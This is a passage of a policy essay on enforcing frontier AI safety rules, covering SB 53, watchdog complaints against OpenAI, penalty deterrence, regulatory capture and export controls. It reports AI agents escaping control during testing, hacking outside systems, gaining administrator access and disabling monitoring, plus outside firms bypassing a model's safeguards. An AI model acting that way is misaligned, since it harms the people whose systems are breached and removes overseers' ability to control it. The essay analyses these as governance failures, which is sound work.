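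SB 53 therefore deals mainly with noncompliance, because a company that breaks its own framework also breaks the law and can be fined. It does little about insignificance, since a modest framework is legal as long as it covers the required subjects. It partly addresses instability by requiring a company to explain why it weakened a promise. This is an improvement on Google DeepMind's changes in version 3.0, for which Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification.

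Two complaints against OpenAI, both from a non-profit watchdog called the Midas Project, show how much depends on a framework's exact wording.

#### The February complaint

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards to stop models with this rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

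OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a High rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but said it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

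OpenAI published this clarification in the safety report released with the model, so it settled the meaning of its own rule just as the rule was about to constrain it. OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but such an interpretation can have the same effect as an amendment. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. If they read safety frameworks the same way, companies would have a reason to write them clearly.

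#### The September complaint

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document for legal purposes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the framework committed OpenAI to assessing every new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

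OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had published no tiers for any of them and no risk assessment for loss of control. The Hugging Face intrusion also happened in July.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It had published assessments of these models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so the assessments made under it can't fully replace the missing ones.

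The September complaint looks stronger than the February one because the alleged omission is easier to check. Anyone can look for a tier in a published report, whereas the February dispute depends on how to interpret a sentence and how to measure autonomy. OpenAI may still have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute would be about whether it had to publish them. That depends on the framework's wording and on SB 53's separate requirement to publish summaries of risk assessments.

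The reports on GPT-6 Astra also show that a threshold may do little to restrict a company that decides what follows from crossing it. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, and released it. A Critical rating could halt development, but the framework lets OpenAI's leadership decide that the company's safeguards reduce the risk enough, so the release did not necessarily violate the framework.

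### Does legal force make companies promise less?

Fining companies for breaking their safety promises gives them a reason to make vague ones. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicate honestly about it. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to remove any number or deadline it might miss, and the public would then know less about its plans than before the law.

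The timing of the changes only partly supports this objection. OpenAI adopted its clause on competitors in April 2025, more than eight months before SB 53 took effect. xAI weakened its framework in August 2025, before the governor had signed the law. In its February draft, xAI had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but in the August version it said only that it "may" do so. It also removed specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

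Competition explains these changes at least as well as the regulation companies could see coming, though that regulation may have influenced some of them. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping its pause. The Future of Life Institute found that several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and Europe. They wrote more about how they assess risks but promised less about when they would stop.

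A company can also respond to the law more subtly, by keeping its ambitious promises in a different document. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance document mainly covers models that Anthropic has released to outsiders, and its definition of large-scale harm is close to the law's. Anthropic still described the Responsible Scaling Policy as "voluntary" when it removed the pause two months later, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. OpenAI also has two documents now, although its legal one covers loss of control and manipulation, so it isn't simply a weaker copy. Anyone who wants to enforce a promise must first establish which document contains it.

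Legislators can limit this problem by requiring every framework to include a measurable threshold for each major risk and a specific response to crossing it. A company could no longer avoid liability by leaving them out. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for signatories to set measurable risk thresholds with safety margins. Companies could still promise no more than the law requires, but those requirements could constrain them to some extent.

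### The case for rules that companies can revise

A safety rule for AI can become outdated within months. A framework frozen in 2023 would have left out risks that companies recognised later, such as those Google DeepMind has since added: harmful manipulation, misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) and the use of models inside the company. A threshold can also turn out to measure the wrong thing, and keeping it would take effort away from a better test. Stelling and colleagues accept that some weaker wording may reflect what a company has learned, or a change in what it discloses rather than in what it does.

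This is a good argument for letting companies revise their frameworks often, but not for letting them make every revision alone. A company could immediately make changes such as replacing a test that has become too easy for its models, and publish its reasons. It would need someone else's consent to accept a risk it had previously ruled out, whether by lowering a safeguard or by removing a promise to stop. Preclearance under the Voting Rights Act was a stricter version of this arrangement.

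The hardest part would be choosing who gives consent. A regulator without technical staff might approve everything or take months to approve anything. Anthropic's Trust knows the company better and already has to approve some decisions that rely on comparisons with competitors, so also requiring its consent to weaken safeguards would be a fairly small step. An outside evaluator could advise the Trust on whether a change was a technical correction or made the safeguards weaker.

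A waiting period would be simpler still. Legislators could let companies strengthen a safeguard at once but make them wait 90 days to weaken one, and keep the old rule in force for any model already in training. A company could still lower its standards for future models, but not for a finished model that had just failed to meet them.

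## Check whether the penalty can be used and is large enough

A company that cannot rewrite a rule can still break it, and breaking it is sometimes cheaper than complying. A penalty prevents this only if it is large enough and the company expects to face it. SB 53's fines are far too small to worry a frontier developer. Closing a developer down would be a large enough penalty, but it would harm so many other people that officials would hardly ever do it. The actions that put the most pressure on AI companies in 2026 came under older, more general laws.

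### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money obeys a rule if

pF > G

- p is the probability that the company pays the penalty if it breaks the rule.
- F is the size of the penalty, including any legal fees and lost customers.
- G is what the company gains from the breach.

The inequality for Gujarat's auditors has the same form, with q and D in place of p and F.

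The probability is often smaller than it looks, because someone has to discover the breach, bring a case and win it. If the chances of these steps are 50, 40 and 50 per cent, p is 10 per cent, and a $10 million fine won't deter a breach worth more than $1 million. Delay weakens the penalty further, because the company benefits immediately but can put off the fine for years by appealing.

Some companies would comply without a penalty because their managers believe in the rule or would be ashamed to break it. The penalty matters most when competition makes the rule expensive to follow, and goodwill is least reliable then.

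### What the current fines are worth

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that breaks SB 53 owes up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the money. The maximum was $10 million before late amendments to the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing of 2 November. That is about $128,000 a minute, so the company brings in revenue equal to SB 53's maximum fine in under eight minutes.

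The formula compares the fine with the gain from the breach, so revenue gives only a sense of scale. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue has a new model that will increase that revenue by 10 per cent, and can release it a week early by skipping a required safety assessment. Before costs, the extra week brings in about $130 million. The table compares that gain with the maximum fines under three laws.

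| Law | Maximum fine | Time to earn it at Anthropic's rate | What would outweigh a $130 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Under 8 minutes | 130 violations, with certain punishment |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | About 11 days | A 6% chance of the maximum fine |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | About 1 second | 52,000 violations, with certain punishment |

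SB 53's maximum penalty is far too small in this example. The Midas Project's September complaint concerned three OpenAI releases, and even if a court counted each one as a separate violation, the maximum would be $3 million. A finding that a company broke the law could cost it more than the fine, because customers might leave and other people might use the finding in their own lawsuits, but those losses would have to be very large to close the gap.

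The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue, so it can deter even when the chance of a fine is modest. The figure in the table assumes annual revenue of $68 billion, four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. But the Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, which can be much lower for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A full year at that rate would put the maximum fine at about $170 million, and the chance of receiving it would have to exceed 75 per cent to outweigh the same gain.

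The Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, looks weakest, but its total penalty has no fixed ceiling because it depends on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a similar one on advertising, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. This dependence on the count makes it hard for a company, or anyone judging whether the law deters it, to work out F in advance.

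### Penalties too drastic to use

Raising F often fails to make up for a low p, because p falls as F rises. Officials hesitate to ruin a company over a modest breach, and judges look for reasons not to. Suppose a regulator would impose a $200 million fine for one breach in ten. The expected penalty is $20 million per breach. If its only sanction were a closure that cost the company $500 billion, and it would order that for one breach in 100,000, the expected penalty would be $5 million, so the larger sanction would deter less.

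In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended a graded series of sanctions, which they drew as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion, where most cases should end. If the company resists, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a civil fine, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and finally its loss. The regulator moves back down when the company cooperates.

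Escalating penalties gradually makes threats easier to believe, because each step is only a little worse than the last and officials can justify it by pointing to the company's refusal at the previous step. It also suits both cooperative and resistant companies, since punishing everyone from the start antagonises managers who wanted to comply, while relying on persuasion alone lets others exploit the regulator's patience. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that having a severe final sanction helps a regulator start gently, because both sides know where continued resistance leads.

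OpenAI's board lacked the middle of the pyramid in 2023, when its main power was to dismiss the chief executive. SB 53's penalty section doesn't provide for halting a release, so the law lacks the top. A legislature could add steps without making any of them extreme. A developer that failed to publish a risk assessment might receive a written notice, then owe $1 million for each day of delay, then 1 per cent of its annual turnover, and finally lose the right to release new models until it complied. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of turnover, the 1 per cent fine would be about $680 million. The daily fine would be too small to outweigh a gain of $130 million, but the company would know that larger penalties would follow if it still didn't comply.

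Graded penalties work badly when the first breach could be disastrous. A warning, which is a reasonable response to a late report, would do too little about a model that is already attacking hospitals. The regulator also needs time to see how the company reacts to each step, and an AI developer may release several models before the next one. Legislators can address both problems by letting the regulator skip steps in an emergency, if the law defines what counts as one.

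### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls over the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which covers harm to a whole community or a large number of people. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, while removing their safeguards and ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The nuisance claim is that this testing endangers anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer.

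The intrusion was one of many incidents, according to the complaint. Other targets included foreign government health databases and OpenAI's own infrastructure, where agents obtained administrator-level access. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

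Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of any money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the violations. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each of the two defendants would owe at most $200,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled Californians, the maximum would be $2.5 billion each. The court orders may matter more than the money, because they could change how OpenAI tests its next models.

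OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

This reply does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people, since other companies' escapes don't affect whether OpenAI's own statements were true. But it does point to a real risk that other developers may decide it is safer to publish less, because the suit draws partly on OpenAI's own publications, including its October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Courts and regulators can reduce this risk by treating problems that a company reports promptly more leniently than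 problems it hides. Bonta could fairly respond that, by his account, OpenAI refused to give investigators the full list.

SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the suit. State officials had already decided that the intrusion was not a reportable incident under the law. Its penalty section also offers only small fines, whereas the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law let a court order a company to change its conduct. SB 53 may still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice, which could include a breach of SB 53 such as a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework.

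Nuisance cases can take many years. Santa Clara County sued manufacturers of lead paint in 2000, other Californian cities and counties joined, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. At that pace, a judgment against OpenAI would concern models that nobody had used for many years. Bonta could ask for a temporary order much sooner, but he would have to persuade a judge that the danger was too urgent to leave until a trial.

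Other states have also turned to general laws. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT's risks to the public, under laws including its ban on deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, four times the Californian rate. After the intrusion, 15 states wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve evidence, protect employees who report problems, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. A letter like this takes little effort to send and is near the bottom of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but OpenAI has reason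 to take it seriously because each state that signed it can sue.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The US government acted much faster against Anthropic. On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on developers voluntarily showing the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any power to require a licence, but as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out, it did not mention export controls, which let the Commerce Department restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology.

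On 12 June the department used those rules to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week, and Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it turned off both models for everyone. This was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

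The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether the order was justified. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave access to the underlying model's full hacking ability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It adds that the government's letter did not detail its concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Without a written explanation, outsiders cannot judge who was right.

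On 26 June the government let a limited set of approved users return to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The order's effect is unusually clear. Anthropic was selling Fable 5 on the morning of 12 June and said it disagreed with the decision to stop, so without the order it would almost certainly have kept selling the model. The order worked because it took effect immediately, before the Commerce Department had to prove any violation in court, and because every day of delay cost Anthropic money, much as delay cost the railways after 1906.

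The order probably influenced OpenAI as well. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It launched the model broadly only after the administration approved in July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but it had just seen what could happen to a company whose release worried the government.

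### The European Commission's new powers

The EU AI Act comes closest to the graded system that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a provider of general-purpose AI models and evaluate its models. It can negotiate with the provider and make the resulting promises binding. If this isn't enough, it can require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules or for obstructing these steps, so a company cannot escape a penalty just by refusing to hand over evidence.

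No company has yet faced a formal case under these powers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the Commission's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies to its questions, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

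The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers the escapes at all. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption applies to the escapes. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test becomes real-world testing once the models are inside another company's computers. The companies could reply that the term means only tests deliberately conducted outside the laboratory. If the companies win, p is zero for this kind of incident, and a fine of 3 per cent of turnover deters no more than a fine of $1 million.

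### Why older laws came first

The export-control order and California's lawsuit both relied on laws written without frontier AI in mind. These laws could be used partly because they are broad. A ban on unfair business practices doesn't list every practice, so it can reach conduct that nobody predicted. By contrast, the legislators who wrote SB 53 had to define a dangerous AI incident in advance, while the companies the law would cover lobbied over the wording. Older laws also have investigators experienced in using them and decades of court decisions interpreting them.

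A simpler explanation is that the AI laws are new. SB 53 was less than a year old when Bonta sued, and the Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months by early December. A large EU fine in 2027 would suggest that the pattern was due to timing. The older laws have also achieved less than the headlines suggest. California's suit hasn't produced a judgment, and OpenAI had begun to strengthen its safeguards before Bonta filed it. Only the export-control order clearly made a developer do something it didn't want to do.

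Older legal powers can also be poorly suited to the danger. Export controls regulate foreigners' access to a technology. They gave the Commerce Department a way to stop the sale of Fable 5, but they are a clumsy way to make a company monitor its own tests, and restricting a dangerous model to Americans does not make it safe.

### The objection that force without clear rules is unpredictable

The government has still not published its arrangement for reviewing models. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders do not know which models the arrangement covers or who has access to the document. In the Center for American Progress article, Conner argues that the president has taken control of model releases without clear authority from Congress. A president could use that control to delay a critic's model while approving a competitor's, or to give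 one political party early access before an election. Conner concedes in the same article that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* is harsher, calling the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". It suggests that the real motive was the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models. That is speculation, but it is hard to refute when the government gives no reasons.

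Unpredictability also weakens deterrence, and a small change to the formula shows why. Let p₁ be the probability of a penalty if the company breaks the rule and p₀ the probability of the same penalty if it complies. The company gains from complying only if

(p₁ − p₀)F > G

Suppose F is $2 billion. If p₁ is 30 per cent and careful companies are never punished, complying lowers a company's expected penalty by $600 million. If careful companies have a 25 per cent chance of being punished, complying lowers it by only $100 million, which is less than the $130 million gain from releasing a model a week early. A severe penalty can therefore have little effect on safety if careful companies are almost as likely to receive it as careless ones.

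HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic gave the government a preview of Fable 5 and worked with officials on its risks before the release. If the administration's account is right, the safeguards were still inadequate and the order punished a real fault. But no public rule had specified how strong they needed to be. A developer in that position may reasonably put more effort into pleasing officials than into improving its safeguards. HSF Kramer advises companies in similar disputes to consider cooperating with the government, because this may get them a better and faster result than going to court.

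Discretion has some advantages. Officials may need to act within hours, and publishing the details of a flaw could help attackers use it before the company fixes it. A precise threshold also encourages companies to stay just below it, much as Gujarat's auditors reported pollution readings just below the limit.

These are good reasons to keep some tests secret and to allow emergency orders, but not to keep the whole system secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials could keep their hacking tests classified and still publish a measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review their model. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Congress could let the Commerce Department halt a model immediately but make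 the order expire after, for example, 14 days unless officials gave the company written reasons and a judge agreed to extend it. The department could still act within 90 minutes, and the developer would know what it had to fix.

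## Check whether the enforcer will act: capture, capacity and political support

An enforcer can have a clear rule, good information and a usable penalty, and still do nothing. It may be captured, meaning the industry it regulates has steered it towards the industry's interests. It may lack the staff or skill to recognise and prove a violation. Or its political superiors may not want it to act.

These problems all look the same to the public, which sees violations and no penalties, but they need different remedies. A ban on gifts won't help inspectors who are honest but don't understand what they are inspecting, and hiring more engineers won't help if a minister blocks every case.

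| Reason for inaction | Evidence to look for | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The industry worked to influence the enforcer, and its decisions then moved the industry's way | Limits on gifts and on taking jobs in the industry; independent experts; outside review of decisions not to act |
| Lack of capacity | Staff had the evidence in front of them and missed it, or had too many companies to inspect | More staff, better pay and training, shared records |
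| Lack of political support | Superiors cut the budget, blocked cases or rewarded other goals | Fixed terms, protected funding, a right for someone else to bring the case |

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. This happens because a few companies share the benefits while the costs are spread across many people. Suppose a licensing rule that keeps new competitors out of a market costs 10 million households $5 a year each and earns five companies $10 million a year each. Hardly any household will spend an afternoon fighting over $5, but each company would be willing to spend $1 million on lobbying to keep the rule.

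Stigler also proposed inferring a regulation's real purpose from its effects, so if an industry gained, it had probably wanted the rule. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this makes capture far too easy to find. Every regulation leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners always succeeds. They propose that anyone who calls a regulator captured should show three things:

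1. **What the public interest required.** This has to be specific enough for someone else to prove it wrong. The goals in a statute are one possible standard.
2. **A shift in policy** away from that standard and towards what the industry wanted.
3. **Action and intent by the industry**, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

This test excludes even a famous letter about the Interstate Commerce Commission that scholars have long quoted as proof of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the commission's abolition, arguing that its supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and that it would come to share the railways' views. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only what Olney expected. The commission was weak in the 1890s, but much of that weakness came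 from the courts.

Capture also varies in degree. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, express this with a simple formula. If B is the benefit of a regulation, K its cost and C the loss due to capture, then the public gets

B − K − C

Suppose B is 100 and K is 40. If C is 30, the public still gains 30, which they call weak capture. If C is 70, the public loses 10, which is strong capture. Weak capture is a reason to repair the regulation, and only strong capture justifies abolishing it or starting again. They suspect strong capture is rare.

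Stigler worried mostly about companies that use regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think corrosive capture, in which companies weaken the rules or their enforcement to save themselves money, is now more common. It is probably the more relevant danger for AI safety, and repealing the rules would give those companies what they wanted.

The test will miss some real cases of capture because companies seldom leave a record of improper influence. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think people diagnose capture too often. Their standard is sensible for accusing an existing regulator, but someone designing a new one doesn't need that much evidence to ban gifts, because precautions against capture impose little burden.

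### The Minerals Management Service

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started the largest offshore oil spill in US history, at about 4.9 million barrels. Many people considered the federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an obvious case of capture.

In 2008 government investigators reported that nine MMS employees had taken gifts from oil companies, including trips and event tickets, and that two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. MMS also let the industry write some of its rules. Two weeks after the well blew out, MMS finalised a regulation on controlling undersea pressure, using wording from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade group. MMS had adopted the industry's wording dozens of times before, according to *How Oil Regulator's Partnership With Industry Led To Failure*, a news report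 reposted by SEJ. The rule received two favourable comments, one from another industry group and one from BP, the company that leased the rig.

Another popular explanation was that the agency had conflicting duties. MMS leased out the seabed, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated safety. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the national commission that investigated the spill, which concluded that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". The Interior Department broke up the agency within about a month of the explosion.

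The political scientist Christopher Carrigan doubts both explanations. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), a report of a seminar he gave, the gifts and relationships were mainly in a revenue unit that did different work from the safety regulators. The revenue division was run from Colorado, while the regulators worked mostly near the Gulf of Mexico, and the two sides struggled even to share production data. Before the spill, Congress had mostly criticised MMS for collecting too little money, so Carrigan thinks that if one duty was damaging the other, regulation was probably damaging revenue collection. He does find that federal agencies that combine regulation with other work perform worse on average, but this could be because such work is harder to coordinate.

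Carrigan puts more weight on politics. In *Reform in Real Time*, he counts the congressional hearings at which MMS staff testified. Between 1982 and 1995, 22 of them included substantial discussion of offshore regulation. Between 1996 and 2009, only one dealt with regulation to any important extent, and it was mainly about drilling on land. Over the same years, Congress waived royalties to encourage deep-water drilling, and presidents of both parties opened more of the seabed. Voters also shifted toward favoring growth. In 1990 they told Gallup by almost four to one that protecting the environment should come before economic growth, but by early 2010 growth led by 15 percentage points.

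MMS also badly lacked capacity. The number of producing wells in the Gulf in more than 1,000 feet of water rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009, but at the time of the explosion the agency had only about 60 inspectors there. It did not require the pressure test that the rig's crew misread shortly before the blowout. An agency with so few experts might borrow the industry's wording simply because it could not write its own.

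Carpenter and Moss's test gives a mixed result. The law set a standard by requiring safe drilling, and policy did move towards what oil companies wanted. As evidence of industry action, the commission found that attempts to strengthen oversight were "regularly and intensely resisted" (quoted in Grossman, 2011). But it also blamed members of Congress and several administrations (passage reproduced in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure*, 2011), so it is hard to tell how much of the shift the industry caused. Oil companies may have helped to create the political enthusiasm for drilling, in which case Carrigan's explanation and capture overlap. On the available evidence, weak corrosive capture is plausible, but a lack of capacity and political support is better established.

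The break-up was meant to remedy conflicting duties, but Carrigan finds that it changed little about how the staff worked together. The administration also asked for $100 million more for the regulator, whose director hoped to hire 200 inspectors, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010). That request addressed the shortage of capacity more directly than the break-up did. Political attention faded. Hearings that covered regulation rose to 13 in 2010 but fell to three in 2012, and by March 2011 voters favoured growth over the environment by a wider margin than before the spill.

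### The SEC and Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays existing investors with new investors' money. By the time he confessed in December 2008, the SEC, Wall Street's regulator, had received six detailed complaints about him. The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, concluded that the agency could have exposed the scheme at any time from June 1992 if it had taken basic steps and followed them up, according to ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says*.

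The SEC investigated Madoff several times. In 2004 and 2005, two of its offices examined him at the same time without knowing about each other, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*. The examiners were "relatively inexperienced". Staff caught him in lies but did not pursue them. When Madoff attributed his remarkable returns to a "gut feel" for the market, they accepted the explanation. Nobody properly checked whether the trades he described had taken place.

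According to the lawyer Cydney Posner, in *Inspector General concludes Madoff investigation bungled and bungled and bungled and bungled*, Kotz found no evidence that a financial or other improper connection with Madoff influenced anyone who worked on these inquiries. Capture is therefore a poor explanation for why the SEC failed the public. There was no sign that the securities industry had pushed it to ignore fraud, and honest firms had good reason to want Madoff caught.

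Carpenter and Moss discuss "cultural capture", in which regulators absorb an industry's assumptions without noticing. This form of capture is harder to rule out. Junior examiners may have deferred to Madoff because he was so eminent, or because they didn't know what to ask. More experienced colleagues would have helped in either case, while stricter ethics rules would have done almost nothing.

The SEC's failure shows that counting inspections can mislead. In 2006, an observer could have cited the repeated examinations of Madoff as evidence that the regulator was active. An AI regulator could similarly request a developer's test results, read its explanations and close the file, even if no one on the regulator's staff could tell that a result was implausible.

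### How a health administration undid its own penalties

*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an experiment that tested what happens when the information is good and the penalty is adequate but the officials in charge don't want to impose it. The experiment took place in Udaipur, a poor rural district in Rajasthan, India, where government nurses were supposed to staff small health centres six days a week. An earlier survey had found the centres closed 56 per cent of the time.

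A local non-profit, Seva Mandir, agreed with the government to monitor nurses' attendance. At 33 randomly chosen centres with one nurse, it monitored her every Monday, when all nurses had orders to be at their centre. Another 39 single-nurse centres served as controls. At 16 centres with two nurses, it monitored the newer one three days a week, with 12 centres as controls. Monitored nurses had to stamp a register three times a day with a tamper-proof time clock.

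The penalties, which the district's chief health officer announced in February 2006, were lenient. A nurse would lose pay for each absence only if she missed more than half of her monitored days in a month, and she would be suspended if she did so again in a second month.

The researchers measured the results with unannounced visits. The table shows how often visitors found the nurse present on Mondays at centres with one nurse.

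| Period | Monitored nurses | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

By July 2007 the monitored nurses were attending less often than the control group, about 25 per cent of the time compared with 35 per cent. The gain at the two-nurse centres also disappeared, though more slowly.

The official records show how this happened. As nurses stopped coming to work, the records showed more "exempt days" rather than more absences. On an exempt day, a nurse supposedly had other duties, such as a survey or a vaccination round, and only her supervisors could verify this. The number of official meetings had not increased, and the supervisors would not show the researchers their lists. Some nurses also broke their time clocks, in some cases apparently by throwing them at a wall, because nobody could monitor them until they got a new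 one.

Banerjee and colleagues think the health officials could not openly refuse a scheme that the head of the district wanted, but faced pressure from the nurses to end it. Cancelling it would have been embarrassing because it asked nurses to turn up only half the time. Granting exemptions was easier, and it left the head of the district with nobody to discipline, because on paper everyone was following the rules.

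The officials' motives are partly inferred, but the experiment rules out some other explanations. The penalties were large enough, since the same ones had worked for six months. The officials also had the information they needed, because Seva Mandir sent the chief health officer graphs of the rising exemptions. Nobody with power over the officials objected. Patients might have, but most had already given up on public clinics, and no more of them came when the nurses showed up.

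An assessment of an enforcer should include the exemptions, extensions and waivers it grants as well as the penalties it imposes, because an enforcer under pressure can leave a rule unchanged and excuse everyone from it. It also helps if the officials who grant exemptions don't have to face the complaints when they refuse.

### AI institutes that can test but not compel

Several governments have created institutes to test advanced AI models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the European Union and 19 countries, leaving out the United States and China because they host the frontier developers. Eleven of these jurisdictions had a body for evaluating AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on what it found. None of the named safety or evaluation institutes, including those of Britain, Japan, Korea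 and Singapore, had enforcement powers.

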